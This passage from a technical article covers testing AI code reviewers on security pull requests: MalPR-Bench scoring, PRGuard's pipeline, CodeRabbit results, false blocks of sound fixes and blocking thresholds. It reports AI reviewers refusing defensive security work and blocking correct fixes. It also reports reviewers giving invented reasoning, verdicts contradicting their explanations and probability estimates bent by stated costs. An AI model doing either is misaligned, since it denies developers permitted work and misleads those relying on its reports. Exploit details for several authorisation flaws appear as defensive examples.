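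The new code checked that the user had access to the project in the address, but not that the run belonged to that project. It passed the identifier to the checkpoint store, which the pull request had not changed, and the store returned whichever checkpoint had that identifier. A user in one project could therefore resume a run in another, read its conversation and make the pending decision. An attacker first needs a valid identifier, a long string that is hard to guess. Chen and colleagues confirmed the attack on a running copy of the platform and rated its severity 6.4 out of 10.

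CodeRabbit blocked this pull request because of how the browser-side code displayed a secret. Even if that finding was right, fixing the display would have left the checkpoint lookup open to every project, yet a test that counted only verdicts would have scored the block as a success.

### Four scores for one review

MalPR-Bench, an August 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests whether a block names the real vulnerability. It gives each review of a vulnerable change four scores of 0 or 1.

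| Score | When it is 1 | What the run-identifier case requires |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict (V) | The reviewer blocks the change | A block |
| Identification (I) | The review describes the affected behaviour, the missing or broken protection, and the consequence | The lookup accepts a user's run identifier without limiting it to the current project, so users can reach other projects' runs |
| Evidence (E) | I is 1, and the review supports the key points with correct facts and code locations | The place where the identifier arrives, the unrestricted lookup, and code showing that the lookup should be restricted |
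| Attributable block (A) | V, I and E are all 1 | All of the above |

In symbols, A = V ∧ I ∧ E, where ∧ means "and". CodeRabbit's review of the run-identifier change scores 1 for V and 0 for both I and E. A finding consisting only of the words "authorisation issue" would also score 0 for I, because the developer could not tell from it which behaviour to change.

A reviewer can also identify the flaw but fail to block the change, which gives I = 1 and V = 0. If the review describes the right mechanism but denies that it affects security, it gets I = 1 and E = 0. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found something similar at Airbnb, where two models read the same code containing an authorisation bypass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it as unconventional code. GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in, a finding that gives a developer a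 reason to stop the merge.

### How MalPR-Bench fixes the right answer in advance

MalPR-Bench contains 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 controls from 44 repositories in eight language families. The controls contain complete fixes, and the next section covers the results on them. The vulnerable changes come from three places:

- Published security advisories supplied 44: the 37 reversed fixes and seven partial fixes described in the previous section. All concern authorisation flaws in web software, so they are closer to an online shop's problems than SecPRBench's systems code is.
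- Project histories supplied 33. In each, developers had fixed a flaw incompletely and a later patch finished the job. Chen and colleagues restored the code as it stood between the two.
- The other 12 are previously undisclosed flaws in production software. PRGuard, a reviewer that the same team built, found them.

Fourteen of the 33 history cases served to develop PRGuard, and the team left them out of the results.

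Every case has a rubric that Chen and colleagues froze before grading. It records the expected verdict, the target vulnerability and the points a review must support with evidence. It also lists acceptable alternative descriptions and nearby findings that earn no credit. If the team later changed a rubric, they discarded every grade that depended on it and regraded those reviews.

Two language models proposed the I and E scores without knowing which system had written the review. Two people then jointly settled the models' disagreements and checked some of the agreements, so we don't know how often two people scoring independently would give the same score.

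PRGuard returns a verdict, so Chen and colleagues did not have to interpret its output. For CodeRabbit, they counted any actionable security finding rated Critical or Major as a block. A team that configures CodeRabbit differently could see more or fewer blocks from the same findings.

### CodeRabbit and PRGuard on 31 changes

CodeRabbit's usage limits and cost kept the comparison to 31 changes: the 19 remaining history cases and the 12 flaws that PRGuard had found. PRGuard ran on DeepSeek v4-pro, an open-weight model.

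| Type of flaw | Changes | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour present in the code | 17 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Required protection missing | 14 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

CodeRabbit blocked two more changes than PRGuard but identified six fewer vulnerabilities. Sixteen of CodeRabbit's 24 blocks (67%) named the real vulnerability, compared with 19 of PRGuard's 22. Because CodeRabbit made only 24 blocks, the 95% interval for its rate is wide, from 47% to 82%. Its other eight blocks would have sent a developer to work on something else.

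Studies of isolated functions have found a similar problem. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond True or False* that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts rested on invented or causally wrong reasoning. This also fits the SecPRBench results, where in 68% of misses the reviewer reported a different problem in the right file.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer. PRGuard's developers wrote the benchmark, and 12 of the 31 flaws are in the set because PRGuard found them. The version that found them used GPT-5.5, and the team ran the DeepSeek version separately after freezing the rubrics. But the two versions share a design, so flaws that one can find are probably easier for the other to find.

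PRGuard's lead disappears without the 12 changes whose flaws it had found. On those 12, PRGuard and CodeRabbit each blocked ten, but all ten of PRGuard's blocks were attributable, compared with four of CodeRabbit's. On the other 19 changes, each system identified 12 vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit produced 12 attributable blocks to PRGuard's nine.

The sample is also small. PRGuard's lead of six vulnerabilities could plausibly be chance unless CodeRabbit found nothing that PRGuard missed. There is stronger evidence that CodeRabbit, a widely used product, blocked real vulnerable changes for the wrong reason, and this finding does not depend on which system is better. However, the selected cases probably make such errors look more common than they are. Among the flaws PRGuard had found, six of CodeRabbit's ten blocks had the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of 14 among the rest.

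### Flaws that consist of something missing

CodeRabbit's wrong diagnoses were concentrated among changes that lacked a required protection, such as an ownership check. It blocked nine of those 14 changes but identified the flaw in only three. PRGuard also blocked nine and identified the flaw in all nine. Nine of the 14 changes come from PRGuard's own discoveries, so the difference partly reflects how the team chose the cases.

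When the vulnerability is a missing check, a reviewer has no line of code to point to, whereas it can point to an unsafe operation. It has to show that a user can reach the sensitive operation without passing a check, and that the program should have one. Evidence for the second claim may be a similar function that makes the check, or a documented rule. Chen and colleagues therefore count a deleted check as unsafe behaviour that is present, because the diff shows the deletion, and count a check as missing when the developer never added it.

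One of the 12 discoveries, in a content management system, involved a permission check that could easily look sufficient. A user could send a request to update a notification, giving a recipient and a notification number. The code checked that the user was allowed to act for the recipient, so an attacker could pass by naming herself. It then loaded the notification by its number and returned the contents without checking whose it was. The numbers ran in sequence, and some notifications contained password-reset codes. Chen and colleagues used one of these codes to log in with full administrator rights. The diff contained all the evidence, but a reviewer had to notice that the code checked the user's access to the recipient and not to the notification.

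The advisory cases support the previous section's warning about reversed fixes. With either GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, PRGuard identified all 37 flaws when the diff showed a protection being removed. It identified only three of seven when the pull request was a repair with one protection left out. A team that tests only with reversed fixes could easily overestimate how well its reviewer handles missing checks.

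### Evidence outside the changed files

CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 flaws that a reviewer could establish from the files in the pull request, but none of the seven that required code from other files. If the location of the needed code made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance about once in 500 times.

But six of those seven flaws were also missing protections, so location may not be the whole explanation. In the case lists, when the evidence was in the changed files, CodeRabbit identified 13 of 16 flaws that were present in the code and three of eight missing protections. Missing protections therefore seem harder to identify even when the evidence is nearby. The data cannot show how much distance adds to the difficulty, because only one of the seven distant cases was a flaw present in the code.

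Letting a reviewer search the whole repository does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent full search access and ran it twice on each of three changes where the evidence was in similar code not directly linked to the change. It blocked the change in four of the six runs but never identified the flaw. On four changes where the evidence was elsewhere in a changed file, it identified three of the flaws. The team picked these cases deliberately, so the results are examples and can't be used to estimate how often Codex misses such flaws.

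Similar code can also mislead a reviewer that finds it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe cases in which Sonnet 4.6 noticed a suspicious pattern, saw an authorisation check on a neighbouring method, and stopped without confirming that the check covered the code in question. The check was a reason to expect one on the new method too, but the model took it as a sign that the new method was safe.

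### How PRGuard separates a suspicion from a finding

A reviewer that goes straight from the diff to a verdict can settle on its first idea and then look only for code that supports it. In PRGuard, one step proposes a vulnerability and another tries to confirm it.

1. **Collect related code.** An ordinary program, with no language model, gathers the functions that call the changed code or are called by it, other places that use the same data, and similar functions that might be expected to make the same checks.
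2. **Describe the change.** A model records how the code behaved before and after, and marks as unknown anything the code does not establish. It does not suggest a vulnerability yet.
3. **Fetch more evidence.** PRGuard compares the description with 21 known ways for a flaw to arise, which the team drew from the 14 development cases. A match can trigger a search for a caller, a place that uses the data, the definition of a check, or a similar function elsewhere. PRGuard also makes a separate list of code to examine based only on the change, so a poor match cannot hide it.
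4. **Propose vulnerabilities.** The model writes down what an attacker could do, the steps of the attack, its effect and any gaps in the proof.
5. **Validate them.** A separate call to the model tests each proposal against the repository and marks it validated, downgraded or rejected. It can request a limited number of missing definitions, but it cannot introduce a different vulnerability.
6. **Decide.** A fixed rule blocks the change if any proposal is validated. If none is validated but at least one is downgraded, PRGuard comments. Otherwise it approves.
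7. **Write the review.** The model explains the result to the developer. It has instructions not to add findings or change the verdict.

The search for similar functions matters when no call or import connects the relevant code. In authentik, a program that manages logins, one pull request changed the login process for devices. The ordinary login process, in another file, applied an access policy. A reviewer would not have found that policy by following function calls from the changed files, but searching for code with the same role revealed it.

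PRGuard's fixed rule prevents it from blocking without a validated proposal, so an auditor can trace a block to a particular claim. But a model does the validation, and it can be wrong. Three of the DeepSeek version's 22 blocks were not attributable.

Strict validation can also let vulnerable changes through. On the 37 reversed fixes, the GPT-5.5 version identified every flaw but blocked only 26 changes. In the other 11 reviews, the developer would have received a correct description of the vulnerability but no block, and a merge gate that checks only the verdict would let those changes through. The DeepSeek version blocked 33 of the 37.

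Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard on the 19 history cases, first with only the diff and then with all its features on. The number of flaws identified rose only slightly, from 13 to 14 with GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 12 with DeepSeek. The number supported by evidence rose more, from 6 to 12 with GPT-5.5 and from 6 to 10 with DeepSeek. Because the full version differed in several ways at once, the test cannot show which step caused the improvement.

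PRGuard's 12 discoveries are better evidence that the approach can work in practice. The researchers narrowed about 890 past changes to about 80 promising ones. PRGuard blocked 19 of them, and people confirmed 14 flaws by reading the source code and built working attacks for 12. Because of the filtering, a team can't use these numbers to predict how many useful blocks it would get from ordinary pull requests.

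### A checklist for grading a team's own blocks

The team can check this on the past vulnerabilities it collected for measuring recall, because each has a reference answer. Blocks from daily work have none, so a security engineer should examine a sample of the blocked changes and write down each one's flaws before reading the AI's review. Otherwise the review may lead her to the same wrong problem.

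1. **Freeze the answer.** To the description of each flaw written for the recall test, add the facts that prove it, other acceptable descriptions and nearby problems that do not count. If anyone edits this later, regrade every review of that case.
2. **Record the verdict that the merge gate received.** A serious comment is not a block if the gate lets the change through. Run each case at least twice. When Chen and colleagues repeated 44 reviews with DeepSeek, the verdict changed in 11 cases and the identification in three.
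3. **Ask what the suggested repair would do.** Airbnb's judge decided this by reading the findings. Where a proof of concept exists, a team can test it: make only the repair that the review asks for and run the proof again. If the attack still works, the block pointed to the wrong problem or to only part of the right one.
4. **Grade the mechanism, not the wording.** In one curl flaw, clearing a setting left its old value in use for later requests. A reviewer explained this but called it a memory error and cited a different line. Two model judges disagreed about it, and Yang and colleagues gave credit because the explanation of the missing reset was right.
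5. **Open every code location that the review cites.** Comments, documentation and tests can be wrong, and the author of a pull request can edit all of them. For a missing check, look for both the unprotected route and a reason why the program needs the check there.
6. **Have people check the automated grades.** Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example in which an outdated comment led a model to believe that a function released some memory. The model correctly reported a use after free but put it in the wrong place, and a model judge accepted the explanation. A person should settle disagreements between graders and recheck some agreements. Count unclear cases separately. Airbnb's judge could not decide on seven of Sonnet 4.6's 40 pull-request reviews.
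7. **Report attributable blocks in two ways.** As a share of all vulnerable changes, they show how often the reviewer stops a flaw and explains it correctly. As a share of blocks on vulnerable changes, they show how far developers can rely on the diagnosis. Give separate figures for missing protections and for flaws whose evidence lies outside the changed files.
8. **Review the whole change again after a block.** CodeRabbit has a command for a full review that disregards its earlier comments. Since 1 October 2026, CodeRabbit (2026) has also offered a setting that stops authors from using commands to resolve its comments or approve their own changes.

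## Measuring how many sound changes and fixes are blocked

A reviewer that blocked every pull request would stop every vulnerable change in the tests described so far, but it would also stop every fix. To measure how often a reviewer wrongly blocks a change, a team has to test it on changes that should pass. Real security fixes are the most useful ones to include.

### Why a security fix is a hard case

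The diff for the shop's search page fix shows the old, vulnerable query, with the visitor's text pasted into it, as removed lines, and the parameterised query as added lines just below. A model that confuses removed lines with added ones will report SQL injection in a change that fixes it.

The rest of the pull request looks alarming too. A careful developer explains in the description that a visitor could read other customers' data, and she adds a test that attempts the attack and checks that it fails. The fix also has to change code that queries databases, checks passwords or manages memory, which reviewers examine most closely. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs its own AI reviewer on its internal code. According to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), any change to a file whose path suggests it is related to security gets the full set of reviewing agents,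 however small the change is. This is sensible for catching flaws, but it also means more agents could object to a fix.

Other flaws near a fix can also lead a reviewer to block it. In one of Airbnb's repository tests, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for a flaw that disclosed private messages through one endpoint, an address at which a program accepts requests. The model missed it but reported missing permission checks on five related endpoints, and all five reports could have been right. If a reviewer raised the same problems on the pull request that repaired the first endpoint, the findings would be useful, but blocking the pull request would leave six endpoints open instead of five.

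Airbnb's instructions for reviewing pull requests guard against this by telling the agent to leave existing code alone unless the change calls, extends or enables something insecure. Cloudflare has a similar rule. But a block would be correct if the developer had meant to repair all six endpoints and covered only one, so whoever judges the block needs to know what the fix was supposed to repair.

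### Results on 50 complete fixes

MalPR-Bench tests for false blocks by pairing vulnerable changes with complete fixes for the same flaws. The reviewer is given the two versions separately. A reviewer that identifies the flaw should block the vulnerable version and pass the fix, while one that flags any change involving permissions will block both.

Chen and colleagues counted only blocked fixes as errors, so a reviewer could comment on a fix without penalty. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on training models to detect vulnerabilities, describes a stricter check. A model judges whether the detector wrongly reports the repaired flaw and whether it points to the code that now prevents the flaw. This can catch a reviewer that passes a fix without noticing what changed.

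The table shows how many of MalPR-Bench's 50 fixes each reviewer blocked.

| Source of the fix | Fixes | PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | PRGuard with DeepSeek | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project histories | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advisories, paired with a partial fix | 7 | 2 | 1 | Not run |
| Advisories, paired with a reversed fix | 37 | 3 | 3 | Not run |
| All | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0 of 6 |

Five blocked fixes out of 50 is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 21%. For a company that merges 200 security fixes a year, that would mean between about nine and 43 blocked fixes. The result makes a false-block rate of 30% very unlikely on fixes like these, but the sample is too small to show that the rate is low enough for a merge gate. The one-fix difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is too small to show which blocks fewer fixes.

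CodeRabbit blocked none of the six fixes, but that is even weaker evidence. The interval for its rate of wrongly blocked fixes runs from zero to 39%, and a product that wrongly blocked one fix in four would still approve all six about 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues ran this check to see whether PRGuard identified more flaws only because it blocked more changes. They found no sign of that, but six fixes are too few to show that CodeRabbit can be trusted not to block needed fixes.

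In the seven pairs with partial fixes, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 blocked four of the partial fixes and two of the complete ones. In the 37 pairs with reversed fixes, it blocked 26 vulnerable versions and three complete fixes. The two versions in a reversed-fix pair are easier to tell apart because one diff removes a protection and the other adds it. In a partial-fix pair, both diffs look like repairs, so the reviewer has to work out whether a check is still missing, as it does whenever a developer submits a real fix. Seven pairs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are a good reason not to assume that the overall 10% applies to difficult fixes.

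The test may also be easier than daily work in other ways. Chen and colleagues removed the tests from the partial-fix pairs, so reviewers did not see any attack code those tests contained. They left out advisory cases with diffs above 40 kilobytes, and all the advisory fixes concern authorisation in web software. However, a few of the blocks may have been partly justified, because a repository can contain unrelated flaws even when the fix is complete.

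The team also ran OpenAI's Codex agent twice on six sound changes, four of which were complete fixes from the benchmark. Codex blocked one of the six both times, so a second review would not have cleared that block.

### Asking for explanations and repairs

The wording of a team's instructions can also cause false blocks. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), whose authors did not work on MalPR-Bench, tested this on short Python programs. It used more than 700 tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each with one correct program and one faulty one. Models read the task description and the code, without running anything, and judged whether they matched.

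Each model reviewed programs under three prompts. The first required only a yes-or-no verdict, and the second also required a short explanation. The third required the verdict, then an explanation of any problem, then a corrected program. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on MBPP, the largest of the three collections.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
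|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

All five models rejected correct code more often under the third prompt than under the first, on all three collections. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter, while Mistral rejected correct code less often on every collection.

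Stricter prompts caught some more faulty programs. From the first prompt to the third, the number of faulty MBPP programs GPT-4o accepted fell from 19 to almost none, but its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451. A team that counted only missed faults would have considered the third prompt an improvement.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by the main reason given. The most common reason, at 48%, was a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. Other reasons included a requirement that the task did not contain (14%), a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to" (13%), and a misreading of the task (12%). Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some explanations contradicted the verdict, including 61 from GPT-4o. In 93% of those 61 cases, GPT-4o rejected the program although its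 explanation described the code as correct.

The third prompt asked for the verdict first, so that order is not enough to prevent the extra rejections. Asking for suggested repairs in a separate request, after the verdict is final, might help, but the study did not test this.

These results concern requirements, and no model had to find a vulnerability or judge a pull request. The programs were single functions. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and SecPRBench tested none of them. The percentages therefore can't predict how often a current reviewer will block a security fix, but they are a good reason for a team to test for false blocks again whenever it changes the prompt, especially if the new prompt asks for repairs.

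### Running the proposed repair

Jin and Chen also tried a remedy that uses the model's own repair as evidence. When a model rejects a program and proposes a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the repair changed nothing that matters, so the filter overturns the rejection.
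- If the original passes and the repair fails, the model has broken working code, and the filter again overturns the rejection.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the collection's own tests and lets the model judge again up to twice. The rejection stands if that settles nothing.

The filter cut the five models' average rate of wrong rejections from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval. In most cases, it also let through slightly more faulty programs. GPT-4o, for example, went from accepting none of the faulty HumanEval programs to accepting 1.8% of them.

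The filter had an advantage in the experiment that a working team may not have. The collections' tests help define which programs are correct, so running them comes close to looking up the answer, while ordinary projects have less complete tests.

The same filter could do harm in security reviews. Suppose a reviewer correctly blocks the search page for SQL injection and proposes a parameterised query. An ordinary test that searches for "lamp" would get lamps back from both versions, so the filter would classify the repair as unnecessary and overturn a correct block.

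A security version needs a test that carries out the attack. If the attack works on the submitted code and fails on the reviewer's repair, the block was right. If the attack already fails on the submitted code and the ordinary tests pass, the reviewer has to show some other problem to justify the block. One failed attack does not prove a fix is complete, because another attack may still reach the same flaw. An engineer should therefore use the result to question a block, but a script should not clear blocks based on it alone.

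### Refusals, broken output and repeated objections

A reviewer can also block a sound fix by returning no usable verdict. Model providers train their models to refuse requests that could help attackers, and a pull request that describes an attack may look like such a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured refusals of defensive requests on 2,390 real examples from a US student cyber-defense competition. Models refused requests that contained security keywords 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a system harder to attack). Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more common.

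That is good evidence that safeguards hinder defenders, but the requests were not code reviews. There seems to be no published measurement of how often AI reviewers refuse to review security fixes, and no documented case of a refusal delaying one. Developers can't count on a note saying "this is an authorised fix" to overcome a refusal.

AI reviewers sometimes produce broken output, but how often is unknown. A merge gate usually needs the verdict in a fixed format, and a model can produce the wrong format or stop halfway. At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri retried a review up to twice if its output failed a format check or the run ended in an error. Cloudflare retries when a model reaches its output limit and stops mid-sentence. PRGuard's written review can contain a different verdict from the one its fixed rule produces, so Chen and colleagues scored only the rule's verdict. A script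 that looked for the word "block" in the written review could send the gate the wrong result.

Outages and slow reviews can have the same effect. Cloudflare gives most of its reviewing agents five minutes each and the whole group 25. When a model is unavailable, the system switches to an older one from the same family. This keeps changes moving, but the older model may block a different share of fixes, so a team with such a fallback should test it too. Developers caused some of the missing verdicts because they often mistook a long silence for a crash and cancelled reviews that were still running. A message every 30 seconds almost entirely stopped this. Cloudflare does not say how many reviews failed or how many of them held up a security fix.

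A reviewer can also block a sound change by raising a new objection each time the developer deals with the old one. Cloudflare's reviewer gets its earlier findings each time it reviews a change again, drops those the developer has fixed, and normally accepts a reply of "won't fix". These rules limit repeats of old objections but do not prevent new ones. The average change at Cloudflare went through 2.7 reviews, but that includes reviews after useful corrections, so it does not show how often developers had to deal with pointless objections. No study appears to have measured this.

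If each review of a sound fix had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, the chance of at least one false block in three reviews would be 27%. Reviews of the same code are not independent, as Codex's repeated block suggests, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Missed flaws get far more study than blocked fixes

SecPRBench's 265 changes and all of Airbnb's test cases contained a known vulnerability. SecPRBench also ran its reviewers on the repaired versions, but it scored whether they reported the old flaw, not whether they would have blocked the merge. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say they measured recall and not precision, because a finding that matches no known ticket may still be a real flaw. In contrast, MalPR-Bench included 50 complete fixes, but CodeRabbit reviewed only six of them.

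This is probably partly because missed vulnerabilities leave better records. Once discovered, they often have an advisory, a fix and a date. When a reviewer wrongly blocks a fix, the developer usually rewrites it or asks a colleague to override the block, and nobody outside the company hears of it. It is also easier to show that a change contains a particular flaw than to show that it contains none.

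Companies that run blocking reviewers have some of the missing data, but the figures they publish do not show how often sound changes are blocked. Cloudflare counted 288 overrides in 30 days, or 0.6% of the 48,095 changes reviewed. This percentage is not a false-block rate, because the system registers an override before the review starts and the reviewer might have passed some of those changes. Developers may also have overridden correct blocks because the change was urgent. The count leaves out developers who altered sound code just to satisfy the reviewer.

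Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* reports that Cloudflare's reviewer blocked a larger number of merges, 16,000 over four months. That total shows that the reviewer has a substantial effect on what ships. Measuring how often it wrongly blocked a merge would require checking a random sample of the blocked changes to see which were sound.

The imbalance affects which product a team buys. A vendor can raise its published recall by making its reviewer flag more changes, and most current tests would not show the additional false blocks. Until somebody publishes a larger test, a team has to measure false blocks on its own fixes.

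### Replaying past security fixes

A team that has built the recall test already has most of the material, because it has found the fix for each past vulnerability.

1. **Collect every security fix merged in a fixed period.** Include urgent ones and those written by bots. Keep updates to outside packages in a separate group, since some reviewers skip the files involved.
2. **Check that each fix was complete.** Run the attack before and after the fix, and run the ordinary tests. Then search the later history for a second patch to the same flaw. If there is one, the first fix was incomplete and belongs in the recall test. Write down what each fix was meant to repair.
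3. **Rebuild the pull request as the developer submitted it.** Keep the original title, description and tests, even where they describe or carry out an attack, because that wording may be what causes a block. Limit history and web access as in the recall test.
4. **Add a vulnerable partner where possible.** Leave one new protection out of the fix and change nothing else. For a fix with only one protection, reverse it, but report those pairs separately. Review the two versions in separate sessions. If the reviewer blocks both, read its reasons to see whether it understood the difference.
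5. **Add ordinary sound changes to the same files.** If the reviewer blocks 10% of the fixes and 10% of the ordinary changes, it is too strict in general. If it blocks 10% of the fixes and 1% of the others, something about fixes is setting it off.
6. **Run the reviewer as the team will deploy it, at least three times on each change.** Use a copy of the repository with the merge gate turned on, and record what the gate does. Count refusals, unreadable output, timeouts and outages separately from blocks. Record which model answered, in case a fallback replaced the usual one.
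7. **Have a security engineer judge every block.** She should note whether the reviewer reported the repaired flaw as still present, objected to older code, invented a requirement or found a real defect in the fix. In the last case the block was right, and the team has a new vulnerability to repair.
8. **Look for the cause of each false block.** Review the fix again with a plain description, then with the original description but without the attack test. Change one thing at a time and repeat each version, since verdicts can vary by chance.
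9. **Replay some fixes revision by revision.** Feed the reviewer the original series of commits and mark any objection to lines that it had already passed. This gives the team its own measure of repeated new objections.

Evaluators should choose in advance which of the three runs gives the official verdict. They should report false blocks as a share of the sound fixes, and missing verdicts as a separate share. The next table uses the same Wilson intervals as before to show what can be concluded from a given number of fixes.

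| Sound fixes replayed | 95% interval if the reviewer blocks none | 95% interval if it blocks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% to 16% | 3% to 30% |
| 50 | 0% to 7% | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 0% to 4% | 6% to 17% |
| 200 | 0% to 2% | 7% to 15% |

A team needs about 75 fixes with no false blocks to be confident that the false-block rate is below 5%. Most teams will have fewer, but they can add fixes from public projects that use the same language and framework. They should report those results separately because the models may have seen the fixes in training. With only 20 fixes, the individual blocks will be more useful than the rate. If the reviewer blocks three of them because their tests contain attack code, the team knows what to change before it lets the reviewer block a merge.

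## Choosing how strict the reviewer should be

A team can test its reviewer on past changes to measure how often it misses vulnerabilities and how often it blocks sound changes. Most settings that reduce one error increase the other. A team can catch more flaws by blocking on medium findings as well as serious ones, lowering the confidence a finding needs to block a change, or letting any one of several reviewers stop a change, but each of these also blocks more sound changes. The right choice depends on how common vulnerable changes are and how much harm each error does.

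### A thousand changes at two settings

In this hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 pull requests introduce a vulnerability, 30 completely repair one and 950 do neither. The base rate, the share of changes that introduce a vulnerability, is 2%. The reviewer has a standard setting and a strict one.

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 85% |
| Share of fixes blocked | 10% | 20% |
| Share of ordinary changes blocked | 4% | 10% |
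| Vulnerable changes passed | 5 | 3 |
| Vulnerable changes blocked | 15 | 17 |
| Fixes blocked | 3 | 6 |
| Ordinary changes blocked | 38 | 95 |
| Blocks that are right | 15 of 56 (27%) | 17 of 118 (14%) |

On the standard setting, the reviewer approves 96% of ordinary changes, but nearly three in four of its blocks are wrong because ordinary changes outnumber vulnerable ones by almost 50 to one. On the strict setting, it catches two more vulnerabilities but also blocks 60 more sound changes, including three fixes, so only 3% of the extra blocks are right.

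The share of correct blocks is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-block rate across all sound changes. At the standard setting, *f* is 41 out of 980, or 4.2%. The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the base rate.

| Vulnerable changes per 1,000 | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 20 | 27% |
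| 2 | 3% |

A benchmark that pairs each vulnerable change with a sound one has a base rate of 50%, so this reviewer's blocks would look far more reliable there than in daily work. A team can find a minimum for its own base rate by dividing the number of confirmed vulnerabilities introduced in a past year by the number of changes merged that year.

### When a block does less harm than a pass

Let *p* be the probability that a change is vulnerable, *M* the harm from passing a vulnerable change (a miss), and *D* the harm from wrongly blocking a sound one. Passing the change has an expected harm of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*. Blocking does less harm when

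*pM* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to *p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*).

Only the ratio of *M* to *D* matters, so a team can decide how many wrongful blocks it would accept to avoid one miss without estimating the cost of a break-in. The values below are again only illustrations.

| Change | *M* | *D* | Block when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to the shop's search page | 100 | 1 | 1% |
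| Ordinary change to an internal sales report | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Fix for a known vulnerability | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already using | 100 | 300 | 75% |

For an ordinary change, *D* is perhaps an hour of a developer's time. For a fix, it also includes the risk that someone exploits the old flaw while the fix is delayed. The reviewer should therefore block a change with a 10% chance of being vulnerable if it adds a feature to the search page, but approve it if it fixes a known flaw there.

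Applying these values to the 1,000 changes shows that using one setting for everything does more harm than using a different setting for fixes. If every wrongful block did one unit of harm, the strict setting would be clearly better than the standard one, with a total of 401 units against 541. If each blocked fix does 50 units, the strict setting loses its advantage, with 695 units against 688. A gate that used the strict setting for ordinary changes and the standard one for fixes would do 545 units.

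Such a gate needs a reliable way to recognise a fix. If it relies on the change's title, anyone can get the softer rule by writing "security fix" there. A link to a vulnerability that the security team has confirmed is harder to fake, although a change with a genuine link can still contain code unrelated to the fix.

The formula assumes that passing a vulnerable change is equally harmful whatever the change was for. But an incomplete fix that repairs the search page and leaves the same flaw in the price filter still makes the shop safer than it was, as long as nobody closes the ticket and stops looking. In that case, *M* is smaller and the threshold is higher.

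The formula also assumes that a correct block leads to a repair. CodeRabbit's misdiagnosed blocks in MalPR-Bench give reason to doubt this. If only a share *a* of correct blocks leads to a repair, the threshold becomes *D* / (*D* + *aM*). When *a* is two-thirds, the 1% threshold rises to 1.5% and the 33% threshold rises to 43%, so poor diagnoses weaken the case for blocking more when a wrongful block does more harm.

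### Getting a usable probability from a model

The rule needs a value for *p*, but most reviewers return a severity label. A team could instead describe the two harms in the prompt and let the model decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *When Policies Change Probabilities*.

Four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5) reviewed AI-written patches for 360 issues from Python projects. Each issue had one patch that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed. The models read the patches and the surrounding code, without tools, and estimated the probability that each patch would fail. One prompt described accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one as equally bad. The other described accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad, and gave the resulting threshold for rejection, a 9.1% probability of failure.

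The costs should not have affected the probability, since the patch and the evidence were the same. But the models' estimates differed between the two prompts by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of that was ordinary variation, because the models also changed their answers when given the same prompt twice. The difference beyond that variation was 2 to 7 points, and for DeepSeek it could have been chance.

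The direction of the shift is more worrying than its size. In a balanced subset of the cases, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 reported a lower risk, by 7 to 10 points on average, when the prompt set a higher penalty for bad patches. Grok's average barely changed. Mistral often gave the printed threshold as its estimate.

Kudum and colleagues then scored the decisions, giving 10 penalty points for each bad patch accepted and 1 for each good patch rejected. Rejecting everything would result in 1 point per issue. The models' own decisions under the high-cost prompt resulted in between 1.37 and 3.74 points per issue. When they took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 9.1% threshold in code, the penalty fell to between 1.00 and 1.13 points.

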